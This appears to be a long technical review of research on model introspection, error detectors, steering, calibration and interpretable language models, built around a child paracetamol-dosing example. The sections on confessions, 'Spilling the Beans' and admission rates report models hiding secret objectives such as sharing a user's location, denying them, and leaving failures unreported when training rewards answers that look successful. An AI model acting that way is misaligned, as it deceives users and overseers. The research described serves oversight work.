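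In later work, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models can detect that something was injected but tend to make up what it was, with "apple" the most common wrong guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that models could still report an injection under some prompts when asked after it had stopped. The injected state persisted and later processing read it, so the result can be explained without a separate process that monitors the model's states.

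Training also affects whether a model reports what it can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma3-27B before and after post-training. The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The post-trained model made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of injections. When the researchers removed the direction that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. Training models to deny having inner states may have suppressed accurate reports along with invented ones. Training an assistant to sound assured might also suppress its reports of doubt, though this experiment did not test that.

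### The "reality check" of May 2026

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must require privileged access and must show that the model represents something about its own states. Showing that an output depends on internal states is not enough, because every output does.

Singh and colleagues began with experiments in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal representations, show the model some examples, and have it predict the group of new sentences. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that models can read their own states. Singh's team trained simple probes on the input embeddings alone, and these matched or beat the models. In another version of the test, the team shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups no longer followed the sentences' meaning.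 The models' accuracy then fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common group. The models had probably been classifying the sentences themselves rather than reading their own states.

Concept injection passes this check because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and the model may detect only that. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when the models could answer "the prompt was manipulated", they did not reliably distinguish these trials from injections.

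The objection is good but has limits. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that noticing an internal anomaly is itself introspective under Lindsey's criteria, provided the report is grounded and internal.

A nurse using a model could not rely only on an alarm for unusual states, because the model can also give wrong answers in ordinary ones. A model that has learned to recommend adult doses for everyone is in an ordinary state when it recommends one for a child, so the alarm would not go off. Some other errors, such as getting a partly learned drug name wrong, probably do come from unusual states, and the alarm could catch those.

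### What the autumn 2026 studies found inside

Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce these reports. They planted a concept at one of ten words or at none, and the model had to pick the word or answer "none". Three models picked the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The tests used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy would be lower for concepts in general.

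The model's reports depended heavily on two small groups of attention heads. About 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads helped determine which position it named. Zou and colleagues gave the router heads their values from an injection at one word and the gate heads their values from an injection at another. The model usually named the word whose injection had supplied the router heads' values. Resetting the gate heads to their values without an injection suppressed the report, even though the information about position was still present.

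So a model can hold information that it doesn't report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found the same gap during training. They altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, then compared how often the model and a simple probe identified the altered sentence. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the probe was at 99.1% and the model at 89.6%. When they made the change six layers later, the finished base model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

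The probe did better than chance even in networks with random weights. A strong planted change leaves such an obvious trace that it may be easy to locate. Nobody has shown that a wrong dose leaves such a trace.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied whether a model can describe preferences it learned in training. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much noise matters in a washing machine. They never trained it to describe these preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

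They then compared the parts of the model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, models with accurate descriptions averaged 0.34 and those with inaccurate ones 0.08. This comparison offers a way to test whether a report is grounded without trusting the report. An auditor could check whether the parts that set a child's dose also produce the assistant's account of how it sets doses. But a model can describe its rule accurately without identifying the rule as wrong. An assistant that reported "I give 1,000 milligrams to everyone" would pass the test, and someone who knows medicine would still have to spot the error.

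### Detectors that read the model from outside

A hospital with access to the model's internals can mark a set of past answers right or wrong and train a probe to tell them apart, instead of relying on the model's own reports. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell applied this idea to separating true from false statements, and their classifier did this better than output probabilities.

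A model's internal signals can predict its errors much better than the confidence it states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on degraded pictures. On poorly lit pictures, the model got 22% of answers right but stated an average confidence of 87%. A measure of its internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99.

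Some very high scores deserve suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a standard test. But a simple measure of attention in the network's first block scored 0.866 to 0.941, so the test's false answers probably differ from the true ones in superficial ways that real errors might not.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much internal representations improve error detection over a baseline that combined the question, the text of the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. Adding internal representations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when models recalled the codes of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, the codes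 that one model wrote were enough for an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. A hospital that can see token probabilities and repeat questions may therefore lose little by having no access to the model's internals.

A detector can work without access to the model that wrote the answer. The detector in *Grounding Probes* (2026) estimates whether source documents support an answer by reading the internal representations of a second, open model as that model processes the text. A hospital could use it with a rented assistant, but would have to set the alarm threshold to suit the error rate in its own use.

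Self-report is still useful alongside scores computed from a model's internal representations. *CLOSE* (2026) tested models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. It compared two ways of catching these false objects: asking the model whether each object was present, and computing a score from its internal representations. In one model, 36% of the false objects were caught by only one of the two methods. When a model wrongly confirmed an object, the score usually ranked that object among the riskiest 35%. Combining the two methods gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for asking alone.

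One reason for the difference is that when a model confidently invents something, its answer contains no words of doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared many detection methods and found that methods based on the model's words were the worst at catching these inventions. Among measures of uncertainty, those based on the model's internal states were the best.

In the tests reported in *Detection Without Correction*, steering the models did not correct the errors that the detector could find.

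### Rewarding a separate confession

A model may also detect a failure but not report it, because training rewards answers that look successful. In December 2025, OpenAI described a remedy called confessions, developed by Joglekar and colleagues. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it did what was asked. Training rewards this account only for honesty, and its score does not affect the reward for the answer.

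Scoring the confession separately from the answer removes a reason for the model to lie. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly passes the 1,000-milligram answer and gives it 1 point. If admitting the error cancelled that point, the model would score higher by staying silent. If a separate judge scores the confession, the answer keeps its point and an honest confession can earn another.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a low false-negative rate for confessions, meaning that models that misbehaved usually admitted it. This is good evidence about misbehaviour such as ignoring an instruction, where the text contains both the instruction and the violation, but weaker evidence about honest mistakes. Rewarding honesty encourages a model to report the errors it detects, but an assistant that wrongly gives a figure of 1,000 milligrams without detecting the error can honestly report that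 it made none.

Confession training also changes the weights that produce the answers, so it could change the answers too. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into a small set of added weights, which are switched off while the main model answers.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and used ordinary training on examples to teach GPT-4.1 to answer each one once correctly and once wrongly, then say truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the trained and original models secret objectives, such as sharing a user's location, and told them to hide these. When asked directly, the trained model almost always admitted to its objectives and rarely confessed to one it didn't have, while the original model always denied having any.

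Honesty generalized strikingly from small admissions to large ones, but the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so anyone who could read them would have known it too. The training made the model more honest about information it plainly had, but the model still pursued the objectives. The method also teaches a model to make mistakes on purpose, which would be undesirable in, for example, a hospital's dosing assistant.

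### Admissions that vary from one training run to the next

Even a model that reports its failures may stop doing so after more training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that already reported failed attempts at an arithmetic puzzle. They trained it 20 times with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures it reported ranged from 26% to 90%.

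Tiny differences were enough to cause this. With the same data and the same random seed, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, and hence how it rounded the results, made the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%. In another test, ten runs that continued from one saved point halfway through training ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

The reward did not specify whether the model should admit failure, so that behaviour was free to vary. Feng and colleagues saw the same effect with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs when no rule governed its use. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

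A model that doesn't report a mistake may still have noticed it. To admit a failure, the model has to check its answer, begin a report and finish it, and it can fail at any of these steps. In the arithmetic puzzle, inserting the paragraph break that normally preceded a report made the model admit failure more often. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't increase admissions further.

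Rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI did, can restore them, but only while the model still sometimes produces them. Feng and colleagues tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour when it fails. This roughly halved the spread of admission rates between runs in the small model, though the model solved fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion weights, the penalty cut the spread by about two-thirds and the model solved slightly more puzzles.

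These models are all small, the tasks are artificial, and limited tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. But a vendor's update could still change how often an assistant reports its errors without changing its accuracy. A hospital could check for this by keeping a set of dosing questions that the assistant has answered wrongly, asking them again after each update, and counting how many of the remaining errors it reports.

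## Combining tracing, steering and error estimates in one model

A hospital could use separate tools to trace a dose, correct it and estimate whether it is right. A single model that supported all three tasks would be easier to manage, and progress on one property might help with the others, although a model can have any one of them without the other two.

### Why no property guarantees another

A model can be perfectly traceable and controllable and still be unable to identify where it is likely to be wrong. For example, a program might have a single rule that answers every question about paracetamol with "1,000 milligrams, 95% sure". Anyone can trace its answers to that rule and edit the rule to change the dose. But 1,000 milligrams is wrong for a four-year-old, and because the stated confidence is always 95%, it can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

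A vendor's sealed model might give confidence estimates that match its success rate for both adults and children, and assign low confidence to most of its errors. The nurse would know which doses to check, but nobody at the hospital could find out what produced a wrong dose or correct the model.

A model may also let people trace a mistake or correct it, but not both. An engineer might use trial and error to find a steering direction that corrects children's doses and changes nothing else, without learning why the doses were too high. An auditor might trace the wrong dose to neurons that the model also needs for adult doses, and so have no safe way to edit them.

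Tracing can make steering and error estimation easier. Developers can use a trace to choose what to edit, then test the trace by checking whether the edit has the expected effect. Tracing outputs to training examples may also show where the model has little relevant training data and is likely to make mistakes.

### Guide Labs' cycle of audit and repair

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a post from March, combines tracing and steering in Steerling-8B. In practice the cycle has four steps:

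1. A person notices a bad output and looks up the concepts that contributed to it.
2. Software retrieves similar documents from 11 billion chunks of training text.
3. The operator suppresses the suspect concepts. Alternatively, the operator replaces the prompt's concept activations with those of a chosen reply, such as "I cannot help with that."
4. The operator runs the prompts again and counts the bad outputs.

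The post's own examples show that the retrieved documents can be only loosely related to an output. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the search returned passages about Abraham Lincoln, one of which says that Lincoln was the 16th president. These passages are on a similar subject, but they don't reveal who the 44th president was.

Guide Labs tested the repair with prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm from WildGuard, a dataset of harmful requests. The base model gave harmful responses to 80% of them, and concept control cut this to 29%. Guide Labs reports that concept control did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples, but the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from differences between the models.

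The post gives no results for harmless prompts, so the model may have begun to refuse those too. Copying the activations of a refusal can also block an output whatever caused it, so it doesn't require a diagnosis. The fall to 29% is therefore weak evidence that the audit found the right concepts. A better test would compare suppressing the diagnosed concepts with suppressing an equal number of other active concepts, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

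The demonstration includes no estimate of the model's errors and no test of whether token probabilities or concept activations could predict them. The cycle starts only when a person notices something wrong, which is easier when the output is instructions for a bomb than when it is a wrong dose that looks normal.

### A familiar name with missing facts

Research on ordinary models has found a mechanism relevant to all three properties. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) identified circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline questions by default. When the model recognises a name, other features switch off this default and the model answers. If it recognises the name but lacks the fact, it may invent an answer, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Paracetamol is a familiar name, so a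 model with this mechanism might answer a question about a child's dose even if it had never learned the dose.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. One such feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

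Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These edits affect recall as well as the decision to answer. Some attention heads fetch facts about a name, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name. Strengthening this feature to make a model more cautious could also make it worse at recalling facts it has learned.

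The "known" feature helps explain invented answers and can be used to cause them, but it is poor at detecting the errors that matter most here, because it is active when the name is familiar and the fact is missing, just as it is for a right answer. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, gives a similar example in which the fact is wrong. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the recognition features affects this answer too.

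Ferrando and colleagues used a different feature to predict errors, in the chat version of the earlier Gemma 2B. They measured its activation just before the answer began and excluded questions that the model declined. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active in news reports about facts not yet established, such as the cause of a fire. This research comes close to finding one variable that explains an error, predicts it and can be edited, but the feature that best predicted errors was not the one that controlled refusals.

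### How steering changes calibration

An edit that corrects a dose can also spoil the estimate of whether the dose is right. Suppose a probe computes a confidence score from the hidden state *h* as v · h, and steering adds αw to the hidden state. The new score is

v · (h + αw) = v · h + α(v · w)

Steering at the layer the probe reads shifts every score by the same amount, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate. If the probe converts scores to probabilities with a logistic function, a shift of 1 raises 80% confidence to 92%. The order of the answers stays the same, so discrimination suffers only if the steering changes which answers are right. Steering at an earlier layer can shift the scores by different amounts and so change their order too.

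There is little evidence on how large this problem is in practice. Yang and colleagues measured side effects of 23 steering methods, including changes in truthfulness, but they did not measure changes in calibration. Most available measurements come from studies that steer confidence itself.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had small models answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they substituted the right answer and recorded how the model's internal state changed. The average difference gave them an "overconfidence" direction in ten components of the model. They subtracted a multiple of this direction while the model stated its confidence, so its answers didn't change. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

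| Steering strength | ECE, Llama-3.2-3B | Brier score, Llama-3.2-3B | ECE, Qwen2.5-3B | Brier score, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.430 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 | 0.245 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Moderate steering helped both models a great deal. But raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered Llama's calibration error and worsened its Brier score, probably because the extra steering pushed right and wrong answers towards the same low confidence. A strength of 0.5 would serve a nurse better, despite its slightly worse calibration.

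Another test by Zhao and colleagues helps to explain why. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's internal confidence signal by 8.5 logits, and replacing it with a different wrong answer lowered the signal by 7.7. The components respond more to whether the answer is the model's own than to whether it is correct.

Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate, also worked better than steering, with a lower calibration error in all four reported comparisons. On PopQA with Llama, its error was 0.008, compared with 0.020 for the best steering. Platt scaling needs labelled answers, but so does choosing the steering strength.

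*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the steering to each question. Before the model answers, a probe uses its internal state to predict how often the model would be right, and steering then moves the stated confidence towards that prediction. This cut calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its original value. But the useful information comes from the probe, so a hospital with access to the model's internals could show the nurse the probe's estimate directly.

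Sparse autoencoder features have been less useful for this purpose. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that removing any one of 300 selected features hardly changed calibration. Steering with the best 128 together slightly worsened accuracy and calibration.

Steering can also change how often a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence cut its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. A hospital that steers its assistant for any reason should therefore remeasure the assistant's calibration and abstention rate, separately for adults and children.

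### Confidence from nearby training examples

Some designs try to get the error estimate from the trace itself. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, judges a prediction partly by the labelled training examples closest to it. The method is for classification, where the possible answers form a fixed list. A small added network compresses the model's hidden states into a form that makes examples easy to compare. The method then uses three quantities:

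- *Similarity* (*q*) counts the nearest training examples, in order of closeness, that have the predicted label and that the model classified correctly. The count stops at the first exception.
- *Distance* (*d*) runs from 1, for an input very close to a training example, to 0, for one further away than any labelled example in a held-out set.
- *Magnitude* (*zᵢ*) is the logit of answer *i*.

The probability of answer *i* is

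(2 + q)^(d zᵢ) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d z_c)

Suppose a classifier judges whether a dose is safe, and the logit for "safe" is 1 higher than the logit for "unsafe". With 98 matching examples and a distance value of 1, the probability of "safe" is 100/101, or 99%. With no matching examples and the same distance value, it is 67%. With 98 matching examples, it falls to 61% if the distance value is 0.1 and to 50% if the distance value is 0. An auditor can read the matching examples used to compute the probability, so the trace and the error estimate come from the same calculation.

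Schmaltz then uses held-out examples to look for a region where accuracy is at least 95% for each true label, and rejects every prediction outside it. The table compares this method with temperature scaling on a similar added network, using Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Both methods learned sentiment from film reviews, so the social media posts were a new kind of text. The factual statements also differed somewhat from those used in training.

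| Test | Accepted, temperature scaling | Right when accepted | Accepted, Schmaltz | Right when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83% | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| Social media posts | 7% | 87% | under 2% | 100% |
| Factual statements | 36% | 88% | 12% | 100% |

The method avoided errors on unfamiliar text mostly by rejecting that text. With a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, it found no region that met the 95% target for factual statements and rejected them all.

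The method also requires the model's representation to preserve the differences that matter, because otherwise unfamiliar input can lie close to the training examples. If the assistant ignores age, its hidden state for a four-year-old may lie close to those for adults. The nearest examples would then be adult doses that it judged correctly, and the method would wrongly estimate a low risk of error.

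*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (Schmaltz, 2025) proposes building such estimates into a language model so that it can check whether it has followed an instruction. Evidence for generated text is still limited. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) tested a training method for this on a small word-ordering task. The method increased the share of outputs that the estimator accepted and generally preserved accuracy.

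In a post on the forum LessWrong, Schmaltz argues that a reliable estimator would effectively resolve the main technical limitations of language models, because software can respond to a rejected answer by searching for more information or trying another method. Schmaltz also defines controllable AI in terms of such estimates. Rejecting answers this way would make a system more dependable, but it is a different kind of control from changing a chosen behaviour, since rejecting a wrong dose doesn't teach the assistant the right one.

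### Concepts that carry uncertainty

Correcting a concept can make an answer worse if the residual still compensates for the old value. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by having the model estimate how uncertain each variable is and how the variables vary together. For one concept *c* and one residual variable *r*, correcting the concept to *c′* changes the expected residual to

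r′ = r + (cov(r, c) / var(c)) × (c′ − c)

The fraction is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the concept. In the earlier dosing example, correcting "child" from 0.75 to 1 left the residual at −190, which made the dose far too low. If the learned fraction is 760, the correction also raises the residual by 760 × 0.25, or 190, to zero. The dose is then 1,000 − 760, or 240 milligrams, which is correct.

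Marcou and colleagues tested the design on image classifiers. With only 22 concepts for 200 bird species, it identified 68.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 49.0% for an earlier model that handled uncertainty in a similar way but had no residual. When they corrected every concept, accuracy rose above 90%. This increase depended on training the model to predict well from corrected concepts. Without that training, corrections had little effect on a model with 500 residual variables.

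The variances could also help a user decide which concepts to check first, but Marcou and colleagues corrected concepts in random order. They measured accuracy and the response to corrections, but not whether the model was more uncertain when it was wrong. The method would be hard to apply to a language model, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. Steerling-8B's roughly 135,000 concepts would need a table of about 18 billion entries, more than twice the number of weights in the model.

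### Scientist AI

The most ambitious of these designs is Scientist AI, a proposal from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and collaborators. The original version, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), calls for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and lets people question its answers step by step. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the argument mathematically. Their system has three stages:

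1. *Preparing the data.* Software rewrites the training text as statements that are either true or false. Most become records of what someone claimed, such as "this leaflet recommends 1,000 milligrams", so the system doesn't have to treat the claim itself as true.
2. *Predicting.* A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true given all the data. A second network, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that bear on the question.
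3. *Releasing the answer.* The software withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too far above the risk of abstaining.

The intermediate statements connect the explanation to the confidence estimate. Suppose the question is whether 1,000 milligrams is safe for a patient, and the Explainer proposes "the patient weighs less than 20 kilograms". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 90%. If it puts the chance that the dose is safe at 1% when the statement is true and 95% when it is false, the answer is

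0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104

or about 10%. The nurse can see which statement lowered the figure and check the child's weight. Unlike an ordinary written explanation, the statement is part of the calculation. But the Predictor's neural network still supplies the 90%, the 1% and the 95%, and the statement doesn't explain how.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm when the software checks its answers in this way. One assumption is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Another is that dangerous Predictors, which would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, are very rare among those that training could produce. They also measure harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, which may differ from the truth.

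The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it offers no protection against a single wrong dose for a child. The paper presents no trained Predictor, and it specifies the first stage only as a list of requirements, without an algorithm to turn ordinary text into suitable statements.

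## What these properties cost in performance

Researchers have compared readable and ordinary models at predicting text, classifying pictures and answering exam questions. The loss in performance they find depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Nobody has measured it for dosing, so a hospital choosing between an ordinary assistant and one whose answers its staff can trace can't yet know how many more wrong doses the traceable one would give.

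### What to hold fixed

- *The same compute*: both models train with the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), which suits a developer with a fixed budget.
- *The same data*: both train on the same text, which matters when good text is scarce.
- *The same size*: both have the same number of weights, which matters to a hospital whose computers can hold only so large a model.
- *The same loss*: the comparison asks how much more compute or data the readable model needs to catch up.

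PRISM scored up to 2.4 percentage points lower than ordinary models after training on the same text, but in one case it needed five times as much text to match their score. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense models with similar ability.

A small gap in loss can take much more compute to close. In the ordinary autoregressive models that Madsen and colleagues trained, loss fell with compute *C* roughly as C^(−0.060). At that rate, a model whose loss is 5% too high would need about 2.3 times as much compute (1.05^(1/0.060)) to close the gap.

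Error estimates have a different kind of cost, because a model that declines doubtful questions also withholds some right answers.

### Rudin's reply to the usual argument

The usual argument that readable structure must weaken a model runs as follows:

1. Ordinary training can choose any model that the architecture allows.
2. Requiring readable structure rules some of these models out.
3. The best model that remains can't be better than the best of them all.
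4. So readable structure makes models worse.

The fourth step doesn't follow, because the best model that remains may be just as good. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is often the case:

1. For many tasks, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate.
2. A large and varied set of good models is likely to include one that people can read.
3. So developers should look for that model before they accept an opaque one, especially for high-stakes decisions.

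The first premise is the Rashomon effect, which also causes problems for post-hoc explanations. It has good support from work by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, cited by Madsen and colleagues, which found that sets of similarly accurate models are large in practice.

The second premise is harder to carry over to language models. Rudin's strongest examples use tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. A language model starts from tokens and has to learn any readable variables. Even if a readable model of equal quality exists, finding it may take too much compute. "Almost equally accurate" can also describe a large gap, since a 5% difference in loss is equivalent to a 2.3-fold difference in compute.

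### What a bottleneck costs, and what a side channel buys back

The loss in performance is easiest to see in image classifiers that must make every prediction from named concepts. Tapli and colleagues compared such classifiers with one that predicts directly from the same image features. They also tried distillation, which trains the concept-based classifier to imitate the direct classifier's scores.

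| Pictures | Direct | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 91.3% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.3% | 33.6% | 35.4% |

Much of this loss came from particular design choices. The bottleneck is trained on scores from a separate model, which rates how well each concept fits each picture. Replacing that model raised the bottleneck's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 85.6% to 90.1%. With stronger picture features as well, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the direct classifier 96.6%. The remaining gap is only 0.5 percentage points, but Tapli and colleagues warn that distilled bottlenecks still need testing for leakage.

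Another way to recover accuracy is to add a side channel, which carries information that bypasses the named concepts. Steerling-8B's unknown concepts and residual are both side channels. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a side channel reduces interpretability. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the side channel's value is replaced with one that doesn't depend on the input.

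If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%. The score also needs a baseline, because if 95% of doses are safe, a model that without its side channel always answers "safe" could still score about 95%.

Debot and Marra found that leading side-channel models rely heavily on the side channel when trained only for accuracy. Penalizing differences between the two predictions made the models rely more on their concepts and respond better to corrections. Developers can adjust the weight of this penalty to choose how much accuracy to trade for readability.

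A side channel can also make up for a final step that is too simple. Suppose a classifier checks doses using two concepts, "the patient is a child" and "this is a child's dose", each 0 or 1. The dose is wrong when exactly one of them is true. If the final step is a weighted sum, it can't express this rule. It would have to score both mismatched cases above both matched ones, but the two mismatched scores always add up to the same total as the two matched scores, whatever the weights. The model will therefore use its side channel even though the concepts are enough to determine the answer. A neural network could combine the concepts correctly, but people couldn't easily read it.

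Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on its performance on several standard tasks. This is consistent with the clear loss of accuracy in a small model trained without a residual, because Steerling-8B was trained with one, parts of which were randomly dropped during training. However, the test left the unknown concepts switched on. Removing those too would show how well the model performs with only its labelled concepts.

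### The Guide Labs scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion language models, each with and without the concept module. The diffusion models write blocks of 64 tokens from left to right, but can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. All the models used the same source of web text and the same optimiser, and their main layers had between about 9 million and 5.7 billion weights.

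The analysis had four steps:

1. At each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text so that each run used about the same compute.
2. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. Its lowest point gives the best size and the best loss for that budget.
3. They fitted power laws through the four lowest points, so that the best size grows as C^(α_P) and the best loss changes as C^(α_L).
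4. They fitted one formula to all the runs in each family:

L(P, D) = L_∞ + A_P / P^α + A_D / D^β

*P* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L_∞* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and tokens. This fit also gives α_D, which measures how fast the best number of training tokens grows with compute. The table shows the results with 90% intervals.

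| Family | α_P (size) | α_D (text) | α_L (loss) | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 0.445 (0.409 to 0.559) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 0.524 (0.412 to 0.632) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 0.481 (0.370 to 0.643) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
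| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 or 0.503 | 0.374 (0.204 to 0.548) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The last family has two values for α_P because the paper's appendix gives 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in a table.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module raises the loss by a small amount that does not grow with scale. They then used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train. The formula in step 4 predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law predicted about 2.25, which was 0.47 too low.

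### Whether the offset is small and fixed

In the study, loss falls faster with added compute for the interpretable models than for ordinary ones. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 13% for ordinary autoregressive models and 15% for those with concepts. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The intervals for the slopes don't overlap in either pair. However, in a June summary of the study, Madsen and colleagues write that the interpretable models have "the same slope and a small constant gap" compared with ordinary ones.

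Because the exponents differ, the ratio between the two losses changes with compute. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the differences in the table would change this ratio by about 7% for autoregressive models and 14% for diffusion models. If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually have lower loss than the ordinary ones.

A more likely explanation, given by Madsen and colleagues, is that the concept module dominates the smallest models. It accounts for 89% of the weights in the smallest model and, by their formula, about two-thirds of the compute. In Steerling-8B it accounts for about 4% of the weights and 3% of the compute. The slopes are therefore steeper partly because the module's share shrinks as the models grow. This is evidence against a rapidly growing penalty, but it doesn't show how large a gap will remain once that share is negligible.

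The estimates of irreducible loss have the same problem. Adding concepts lowered the estimate by 0.66 for autoregressive models and 0.72 for diffusion models. A concept module doesn't make the text more predictable, so these drops probably come from the curve-fitting. The intervals are wide, and the one for diffusion models with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

The study's compute range is also narrower than its description as "three orders of magnitude of compute" suggests. The budgets used for the fits span a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the models with concepts. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

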